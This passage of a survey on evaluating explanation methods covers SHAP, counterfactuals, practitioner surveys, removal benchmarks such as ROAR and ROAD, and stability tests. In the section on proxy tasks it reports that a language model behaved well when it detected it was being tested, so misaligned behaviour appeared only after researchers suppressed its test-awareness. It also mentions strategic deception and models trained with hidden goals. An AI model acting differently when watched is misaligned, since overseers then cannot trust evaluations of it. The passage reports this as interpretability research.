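Correlated features cause another problem, because marginal SHAP also uses inputs that never occur. Suppose the only real inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally common, with outputs −1 and 1. The outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not affect any real prediction, but they do affect the SHAP values. If the output is 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Swapping those two outputs swaps the SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in a similar setting, with data on the diagonal of a grid and functions that average zero.

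#### Anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues call any input that gets a different decision a weak counterfactual, and the nearest such input a strong one. The table summarises the results for all four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The reader knows limits on the gradient and curvature, or the gradient is locally stable and has a known limit |
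| SHAP, marginal averaging | A tree of any depth | The reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when precision is below 100% | The reader knows a limit on the depth, or precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when it is weak | The reader knows a limit on the depth or steepness, or it is strong |

For the limit on steepness, the reader must learn the model's score at the counterfactual as well as its decision. Strong counterfactuals and anchors with 100% precision work even for the largest classes in the table because they describe a whole region. However, software rarely provides such a description. Practical counterfactual searches stop at some nearby input with a different decision, so they return weak counterfactuals.

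The definition is limited in how it treats weak counterfactuals. If the bank tells an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, she learns something true, checkable and useful. The definition still classes this explanation as uninformative, because it uses an average over random inputs, in which a single input has no weight. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm formally if every explanation stands alone, and that these algorithms examine other inputs anyway. Their reply is a good reason to test whether explanations generalise, but it does not support their stronger claim that nobody can deduce any tangible information from an uninformative explanation.

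The definition is also lenient, because any reduction in complexity counts. Gradients therefore count as informative for every finite β, even when β is so large that the slope is useless beyond a very small distance. Günther and colleagues recognise this problem and leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to future work.

### From worst cases to trained models

Models A and B don't look like models a bank would use, because they have a narrow bump at 50% and sudden drops on both sides. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that a rich class contains such models, but not how often training produces them. It also applies only to conclusions drawn from the attribution alone. The bank's data scientist could settle the question about the debt ratio by submitting the same application with a ratio of 49%.

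Günther and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as worst cases, because the class F describes what the reader knows, not how complicated the model is. Even if the bank's model is very smooth, an applicant who has not been told so cannot rule out a rough one, so the gradient is uninformative for her. The data scientist, who limited the curvature during training, can extrapolate from the same gradient. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods are suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act. That conclusion is convincing for someone who receives only a letter, but less so for a regulator who can run the model.

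Calling SHAP values "informative" in the formal sense can mean little in practice for credit models made of many small trees. One can rewrite 500 trees of depth 6 as a single tree of depth at most 3,000, and because that depth has a limit, the model's SHAP values count as informative. But the proof relies on samples of at least 2ᴷ points, where K is the depth limit, and no dataset has 2³⁰⁰⁰ points.

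Günther and colleagues cite researchers who built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so the smoothness condition for gradients does not rule out useful models. Other studies they cite found that ordinary networks often have noisy gradients, while networks trained to resist small disturbances have gradients that people can interpret. This fits the theory, although a gradient that looks sensible is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

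The mechanism behind the result for correlated features occurs in practice, even in a model that nobody designed to mislead. It produced the extreme SHAP values in Borgonovo and colleagues' house-price regression.

Günther and colleagues propose that developers disclose the missing information, such as a limit on curvature or a guarantee of local stability. The applicant would then have to trust the guarantee. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries outsiders would need to check a provider's explanations by pooling many decisions and explanations and looking for inconsistencies. This is difficult partly because two applicants can expose an inconsistency only if the explanation given to one also covers the other. If an explanation holds over a tenth of the range of each of five features, and applicants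 are spread evenly over those ranges, it covers about one applicant in 100,000.

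## Evidence from surveys: how researchers and practitioners justify their methods

A data scientist has several methods to choose from, and the theorems don't prove that any one of them suits her model. Surveys of papers and practitioners give an idea of what people rely on instead of proof. Because surveys are evidence about habits, they can show that a method's users often had little reason to think it right, but not that the method is wrong.

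### What researchers report in their papers

For years, researchers often supported their methods by showing a few explanations that looked sensible. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a way of explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only this kind of anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in 20 overall.

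Anecdotes are weak evidence partly because researchers can pick the best ones. Readers also cannot tell from an odd explanation whether the method is wrong or the model itself is odd.

A quantitative evaluation does not necessarily test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (faithfulness) and coherence (plausibility, or agreement with what people already believe). Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property, often coherence.

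The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed newer work. They searched abstracts from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "interpretability", then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify papers that were mainly about explaining models. They also used Gemini to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617 papers, which the researchers date to 2023 and 2024.

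| What the paper claims to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of what the explanation should achieve | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

At least about 45% of the papers tested faithfulness without giving a formal definition, a minimum that assumes every paper with a definition also ran such a test. Those tests may still be useful, but readers have to infer from the formula what a good score was meant to show.

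The low percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand, roughly one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers, it would report formal definitions in 12% even if no paper had one. The shares for new methods and user studies varied little between conferences, which makes random error less of a concern but would not reveal a mistake that Gemini made across all the conferences.

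The sample is also broader than post-hoc interpretability. Gemini classified about 25% of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanations and about 50% as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. The published results do not separate the two groups. They also include papers from ICLR 2025, which is outside the stated years. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

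The drop from 22% to 11% between the two reviews therefore doesn't show that user studies became less common. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues separately examined one leading conference in each of those fields, they found user studies in about 20% of the relevant papers.

### How practitioners choose and check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only inherently interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

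When asked why they chose their method, 52.9% of the 34 people cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% its popularity and 29.4% rigorous research. Six of the nine people who had used only interpretable models cited rigorous research, but nine is too few for a firm comparison. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation among the 34, and its users named 16 techniques.

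To check whether the explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% ran sanity checks suited to their problem, 35.3% used a quantitative metric and 11.8% ran a user study. Another 14.7% ran no check because the explanations matched their expectations, and 8.8% ran none and were unsure whether the explanations were correct. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

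Nevertheless, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. This is weak evidence for the methods, because a plausible but false explanation could have seemed just as helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The sample was only 34 people, 70.6% of them from academia. The 44.1% who did not know how to check quality were 15 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also go beyond their data when they write that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. They did not ask why people avoided metrics, and people who had never heard of the metrics would have given the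 same answers.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The main users were engineers who wanted to debug the models they had built. Few explanations reached the people affected by the models. Organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the implicit ground truth.

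One company that explained credit-risk models for financial institutions preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to check that the model used the features a person would use. This review can catch a bad model if the explanations are accurate. However, choosing a method because its explanations match intuition could mean rejecting one that correctly showed a model's dependence on postcode.

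The criterion for comparing methods on a loan-repayment model was completeness, which requires a method's values to add up to the right total. Exact Shapley values always do, so meeting this criterion doesn't show whether the individual values answer the loan officer's question.

These interviews are seven years old, and most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Explanations may have a wider audience now. In the 2026 survey, half of the 34 respondents intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, and 29.4% for non-experts. But 44.1% found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, so these readers may not have benefited much.

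### The argument for benchmarks

If experts' intuitions are unreliable and many users do not know what to check, a standard test is an obvious remedy. The argument for one runs as follows:

1. Nobody can normally observe the right explanation. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but its records have no column for the correct reason behind the model's score.
2. Theorems do not select a method. Several methods satisfy reasonable axioms, and none is best in every neighbourhood.
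3. A shared test still permits comparison. Researchers who disagree about what an explanation is can run their methods on the same models and data, apply the same metric and agree on which scored higher.
4. Prediction research advanced this way. Researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adopted the designs that did well before theorists could say why they worked.

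The third step is stronger than it may seem, because comparing methods can expose a weak one that would look good if its researcher published only attractive examples. Scores also let companies choose between thousands of possible settings without running a user study for each. But the third step establishes only that scores can be compared. The claim that a higher score means a better explanation depends on the analogy with prediction in the fourth step.

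Critics object that prediction researchers can directly measure what they want to improve. If a new model classifies more held-out loans correctly, the bank can expect to make fewer mistakes on similar loans. An explanation score is a proxy, so a method that raises it by ten points helps the refused applicant only if the score reflects what she needs from an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that deep learning advanced by trial and error, but argue that this was possible because researchers could measure how useful their models were. They see no comparably clear signal for explanations.

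The contrast is slightly overstated, because accuracy on a benchmark is also a proxy for performance in use. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, compares the stream of new explanation methods to an earlier one of new classification methods, whose practical value the statistician David Hand questioned with the phrase "illusion of progress". But a bank that trusts a misleading accuracy figure will find out when borrowers default, whereas it may never find out that an explanation metric was misleading, since no later event reveals the correct explanation.

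### Quick feedback instead of theory

Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the argument that empirical work should not wait for theory. Its supporters say that new methods can soon help practitioners and give researchers rapid feedback, whereas foundations may take years, and that many existing methods may be too flawed to be worth developing a theory for. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and criteria as well as theorems, and that without these nobody can tell which feedback to believe.

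*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, late 2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and turned to specific problems in making future AI safe. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, which have objective results that researchers can obtain on today's models. Success on these tasks should make the researchers more confident of reaching a larger goal that they cannot yet test.

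The team's main evidence is its experience with sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, the researchers mostly scored them on how well they rebuilt a network's activations for a given degree of sparsity, the two quantities that training already balances. The scores improved, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that the team could not say what a lower, non-zero error meant or how low the error needed to be.

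The researchers learned more from testing sparse autoencoders on tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few of the autoencoder's features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

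This is a good argument for empirical testing but a poor defence of explanation metrics in general. Reconstruction error was precise, easy to compare and open to steady improvement, as a benchmark score should be, but the team learned little from it. The useful test was whether a method let people do something they could not do as well without it. Accuracy itself can sometimes show this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that set a record on ImageNet.

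Scores on test tasks can also be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. It also gives the example of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what its developers intended) in testing. But the model had become better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Researchers measured the difference between its activations for prompts that described a test and those for prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

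Nanda values this case because such a simple technique worked without anything close to a full understanding of the network. Others think understanding is still worth pursuing for its own sake. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that a mechanistic account makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are making progress towards one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and that its team disagrees about how much of it to do. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project shows signs of working.

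Usefulness and understanding are harder to separate when explanations are addressed to people. An engineer can subtract a direction from a network's activations and see that the behaviour changes, even if she can't say why, but the bank's letter has to state a reason, which should be true. People's success at a task is therefore evidence for the letter's explanation only if a false reason would make them fail. Some proxy tasks meet that condition. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

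Moshkovitz and colleagues take a similar position. They want researchers to treat properties such as stability or sparsity as hypotheses, and to confirm that a metric predicts how well people perform a particular task before relying on it. The bank could run the loan-officer test of trustworthiness on several methods. If those with higher faithfulness scores also led to better decisions, the bank could use the score as a quicker way to screen new methods for that job. It would need to repeat the experiment once developers began designing methods to raise the score, because a relationship found among older methods might not hold for the new ones.

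## Benchmarks that change the input: removal and stability tests

Many scores for screening explanation methods come from changing the input. Removal tests delete the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Stability tests alter the input slightly, or rerun the method, and measure how much the explanation changes.

### Deleting features in order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to judge saliency maps without asking whether they look sensible. Their test, which they applied to ImageNet among other collections, works roughly as follows:

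1. Run the trained network on a photograph and record its score for the chosen class, such as 0.9 for "zebra".
2. Use the saliency map to rank the regions of the photograph from most to least important.
3. Paint over the top-ranked region and record the new score.
4. Continue down the ranking, then repeat the test on many photographs and average the results.

Suppose the scores after zero, one, two and three deletions are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.35. This mean is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For *L* deletions it is

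AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [ f(x) − f(x with the top k regions deleted) ]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = L. If deleting regions in a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the AOPC is only 0.175. The map therefore found regions that affected the score more than randomly chosen ones did. The comparison matters because some networks lose confidence quickly whatever one deletes.

A deletion curve plots the model's score against the share of the image removed. *RISE* (2018) rates a map by the area under this curve, so lower is better. It also uses an insertion curve, which starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. A map can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In a photograph of two zebras, for example, restoring one zebra may be enough to raise the score, but the score may not fall until both are removed. For text, the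 comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores apply the same two ideas to a chosen set of words.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map and found that layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradients and an older method called deconvolution. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's score backwards through the layers while keeping its total constant. All five researchers had helped to develop it, which is a good reason to examine the test, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

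A removal test uses only the order of the features. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is (5, 6) and the Shapley values are (3, 4). Both rank x₂ first. If deleting a feature means setting it to 0, both give outputs of 7, 1 and 0 and get the same AOPC of about 4.3. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a measure by Yeh and colleagues that does use the sizes of the attributions:

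infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here *I* is a random change to the input, φ·I is the change in output that the attributions φ predict, and lower values are better. As with the planes fitted to this function, the best-scoring method depends on the inputs tested. The gradient scores a perfect 0 if *I* removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley values score 0 if *I* always removes both features.

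The replacement value matters just as much. Suppose deleting a feature means setting it to its value in (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). Deleting x₂ now changes nothing, so the best order starts with x₁. Shapley values measured against (0, 1) give that order, while those measured against (0, 0) give the reverse. A method therefore has an advantage if it uses the same reference as the test. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that changing the replacement image altered removal scores enough to make saliency methods difficult to compare reliably.

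### Inputs unlike the training data

Painting over patches of a photograph or blanking a field in a loan application produces an input unlike the training data, so the score may fall partly because of the change itself, not only because information was removed. For example, an image network might classify a photograph with a pattern of black squares as a crossword puzzle.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

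The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most photographs. Missing information can explain at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points of accuracy that the original network lost. The rest of the drop came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. A steep deletion curve may show only that the network performs poorly on images with damage of a particular shape.

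### ROAR: retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing this effect by retraining the network. Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested. It replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better score for the method.

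They tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), and trained five networks on each altered dataset. For comparison, they also removed random pixels and the pixels picked out by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the model.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of gradients that discards negative signals) did no better than random removal, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy copies of a map, did not help. But two SmoothGrad variants, one that squares the copies before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal on all three datasets.

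How well the basic methods perform depends partly on how the test treats the sign of each score. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, which moves strongly negative pixels to the top, the basic methods did slightly better than random, even though squaring added no information to the maps.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repetitions. This required 120 training runs, so the paper used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Integrated gradients did poorly in this comparison too. The paper cites this as a sign that benchmarks are necessary, because the method satisfies several axioms and still failed to find the important pixels.

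That conclusion assumes that ROAR measures what the explained model uses, but ROAR, like any importance measure that retrains, evaluates a different model. Suppose a bank's records contain income before and after tax, and its model *f* uses only income before tax. A correct attribution assigns all the importance to that column. ROAR deletes the column and trains a new model, which is just as accurate because it uses income after tax instead. ROAR therefore gives the correct explanation a poor score.

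Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the one that produced the explanations, but argue that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. They also accept that redundant features can hide a fall, and suggest looking for a sudden drop at a later removal level. That check would not help the explanation of *f*, which correctly gives income after tax no credit and so ranks it late.

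Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the same difficulty using generated data with 16 features. Only four features contained a signal about the label, and shared random noise affected all 16 to different degrees. They fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 features without a signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with ROAR it stayed level until those 12 features were gone. They concluded that only ROAR had revealed the bad ranking.

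However, a linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to the 12 other features, because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the four useful ones. Deleting them without retraining therefore damages the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the four useful features alone. ROAR thus correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, while the simpler test correctly shows that the original model depends on the others. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework for faithfulness measures, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

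### ROAD: filling in the removed pixels

Retraining also gives the new network a clue that the original never had: the shape of the holes left by the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object, so ROAR paints over it. The new network can then predict the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

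The effect is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only which pixels had been removed, and none of the image, reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's maps, compared with 85% for a network that saw the complete images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes hard to see by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours:

missing pixel = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + a little noise

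If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel's estimated brightness is 0.5 before noise is added. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all of them together. The noise stops a network from recognising filled-in pixels as exact averages.

Filling in deleted pixels from their neighbours made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by deleting the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by deleting the least important first. With retraining and a fixed fill colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. Filling in from neighbours raised the correlation to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two deletion orders. Their benchmark, ROAD, therefore skips retraining and tests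 the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The choice of filling reversed at least one result. In a comparison of integrated gradients and three variants, researchers deleted the most important pixels first. The SmoothGrad variant came last when they filled the deleted pixels with a fixed colour, but first when they used the new filling.

ROAD is the better fix for post-hoc interpretability because it tests the model being explained and reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But two versions of a test may share a bias, so agreement between them is not evidence that either measures faithfulness.

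### Better scores for blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they presented in revised form at a 2026 workshop. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two removal methods that use neither the model nor the image's content. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle.

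| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR rates a large rectangle of pixels as a much better explanation than scattered pixels, though neither explains anything. A network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but a large rectangle may remove the whole object, such as a bird. ROAD also favours the rectangle, because it can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly but can only fill a large hole with a blur.

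Blurring a saliency map makes its important pixels clump together. Song and colleagues therefore blurred nine kinds of map, including a random one, without using the model or the image, and compared scores across three datasets and three removal levels. Two kinds of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 74 and 76 of the 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

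An inequality from information theory explains why these gains are suspicious. Let *A* be the original map, Ã the blurred one, *X* the image, and *Z* everything about the model that could affect the map. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, blurring cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which altering the map removes all its information about the model but improves its score. Each image has two random pixels, and the label is always the value of the first. The original map marks whichever pixel is important to the model, which is the first pixel half the time. The altered map always marks the first, so it contains no information about the model. But removing the first pixel always destroys the label, so the altered map gets the better score.

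Better scores after blurring a saliency map do not prove that the benchmark is faulty. Blurring adds no information, but it might reduce noise in the map and improve its ranking of pixels, just as averaging repeated measurements gives a more accurate estimate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a fault, because it contains no information about the model for blurring to bring out.

These findings cast doubt on the 2018 rankings. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two top-ranked methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already hinted at the same effect, reporting that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR score to Grad-CAM's level. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurred each method's maps are alongside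 its ROAR or ROAD score, rather than abandoning these benchmarks.

Some newer benchmarks use neither repair. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares saliency methods on eight datasets and measures faithfulness by the area under the insertion curve. The insertion test leaves the model unchanged, but the partly restored images are again unlike the model's training data. RISE, one of the methods compared, produces its maps by hiding random parts of the image, which is close to what the test does.

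### Stability under small changes to the input

Stability is the part of confidence that is easiest to measure, because it requires no opinion about which explanation is right. A common measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance ε of x

For the two-feature function, the gradient is (5, 6) at (1, 1) and (5, 6.4) at (1.1, 1). The explanation changes by 0.4 when the input changes by 0.1, a ratio of 4. No other change to the input gives a larger ratio, so L is 4. A low L is meant to indicate a good explanation, but an explanation that still gave 6 at (1.1, 1) would be wrong, because the slope there is 6.4. The gradient is exact at both points, so L here measures how curved the model is.

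The usual measure of stability divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues objected to this measure because it assumes the model treats nearby inputs alike. They proposed dividing by the change in the model's output or internal activations instead. An explanation can then change sharply where the model does without being counted as unstable.

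Some simple scores can be improved just by rescaling the attributions. *XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that measures sensitivity as the average absolute change in the attributions after a little noise is added to the input. Dividing every attribution by ten makes this score ten times lower, which counts as better. The package's faithfulness score multiplies the size of each attribution by the change in output when its feature changes, so multiplying every attribution by ten makes that score ten times higher. Neither operation changes the relative importance that the explanation assigns to the features.

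Even a well-designed stability measure gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes. If the bank's letter always gives the debt ratio as the reason, the numerator of L is always zero, but the letter is useless to someone refused for late payments. Tests that randomise a model's weights can detect such an explanation.

### Stability between runs

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can return different scores from one run to the next for the same model and input. Because the model's behaviour has not changed, the differences must come from the method.

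Conti and colleagues ask how much of a feature ranking survives it. They run a method many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's scores, and calculate how far apart two distributions *p* and *q* are:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose the scores for debt ratio are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, and those for late payments between 0.2 and 0.4. Half of each distribution overlaps the other, so the first integral is 0.5, the second is 1.5, and d is about 0.67. Conti and colleagues require a distance of at least 0.9 before they treat two features as reliably ordered. A ranking is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number for which its top *k* features all meet this standard.

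In one stability test, researchers ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE (which derives its scores from counterfactuals) 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every input from two datasets, on 96% of inputs from a third and on 74% from the fourth. DiCE's stability was often close to that of a random score generator.

SHAP's results were perfect on two datasets because the number of samples was large enough to make its values almost identical in every run. Using more computation to draw more samples reduces this kind of instability, but it only brings the values closer to the quantity SHAP estimates, which may still be the wrong one for the user's question.

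Conti and colleagues point out that a completely unfaithful method can reach the maximum *k* if its scores settle on different constants. A faithful method can also do badly when two features matter almost equally, because small sampling errors keep reversing their order. In that case, the best response is to report a tie.

### Stability across methods

Researchers sometimes use stability to compare models rather than to compare explanation methods. Elangovan and Ting (2026) show in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that the result can depend on the explanation method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

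Their main measure is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. If each map highlights 80 squares and they share 70, the overlap is 70/90, or about 0.78. They calculated it with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights the gradient separately at every position, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients to weight whole channels.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
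|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks more stable than DenseNet201 when both are explained with LayerCAM, but less stable with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore publish whichever result favours its product. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two methods, and medical device makers to name their explanation method when they apply for approval.

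The reversal shows that one method can't establish a network's stability in general. It doesn't show how often such reversals happen, since the experiment covers two related methods and three networks, and ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. Fine-tuning also changed the networks between the two stages by adjusting layers that had been frozen, so low overlap may accurately reflect those changes.

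Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for uses where explanations are critical, because its average overlap hardly differed between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. But the two methods could have been equally stable while highlighting different parts of the lung on the same X-ray.

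## Controlled tests in which the right answer is known

Removal and stability tests score an explanation without comparing it with a correct one. In a controlled test, researchers set up the model or the data so that they know at least part of the correct answer in advance. They may know only that the explanation should change when the model does, or they may know exactly which feature or hidden behaviour it should reveal.

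### Randomising the model

If a method gives the same explanations after every weight in a trained network is replaced with a random number, it cannot be describing what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers of trained image networks one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Shuffling destroys the relationship between images and labels, so this network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

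Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way. The fine detail in its maps may therefore come more from the photograph than from the network.

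Even with many layers randomised, the outline of a bird remained visible in integrated-gradients maps, but the rank correlation between their signed scores and those from the trained network fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies by pixel values, which randomising the network does not change. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 1 and 10, the reference is black, and a linear model gives them weights of 2, 3 and 1. Their contributions are 0, 3 and 10. With random weights of −1, 2 and −3, the contributions are 0, 2 and −30. A map that ignores signs ranks the pixels in the same order both times, although the brightest pixel has gone from the highest signed score to the lowest. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

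### Criticisms and repairs of the randomisation test

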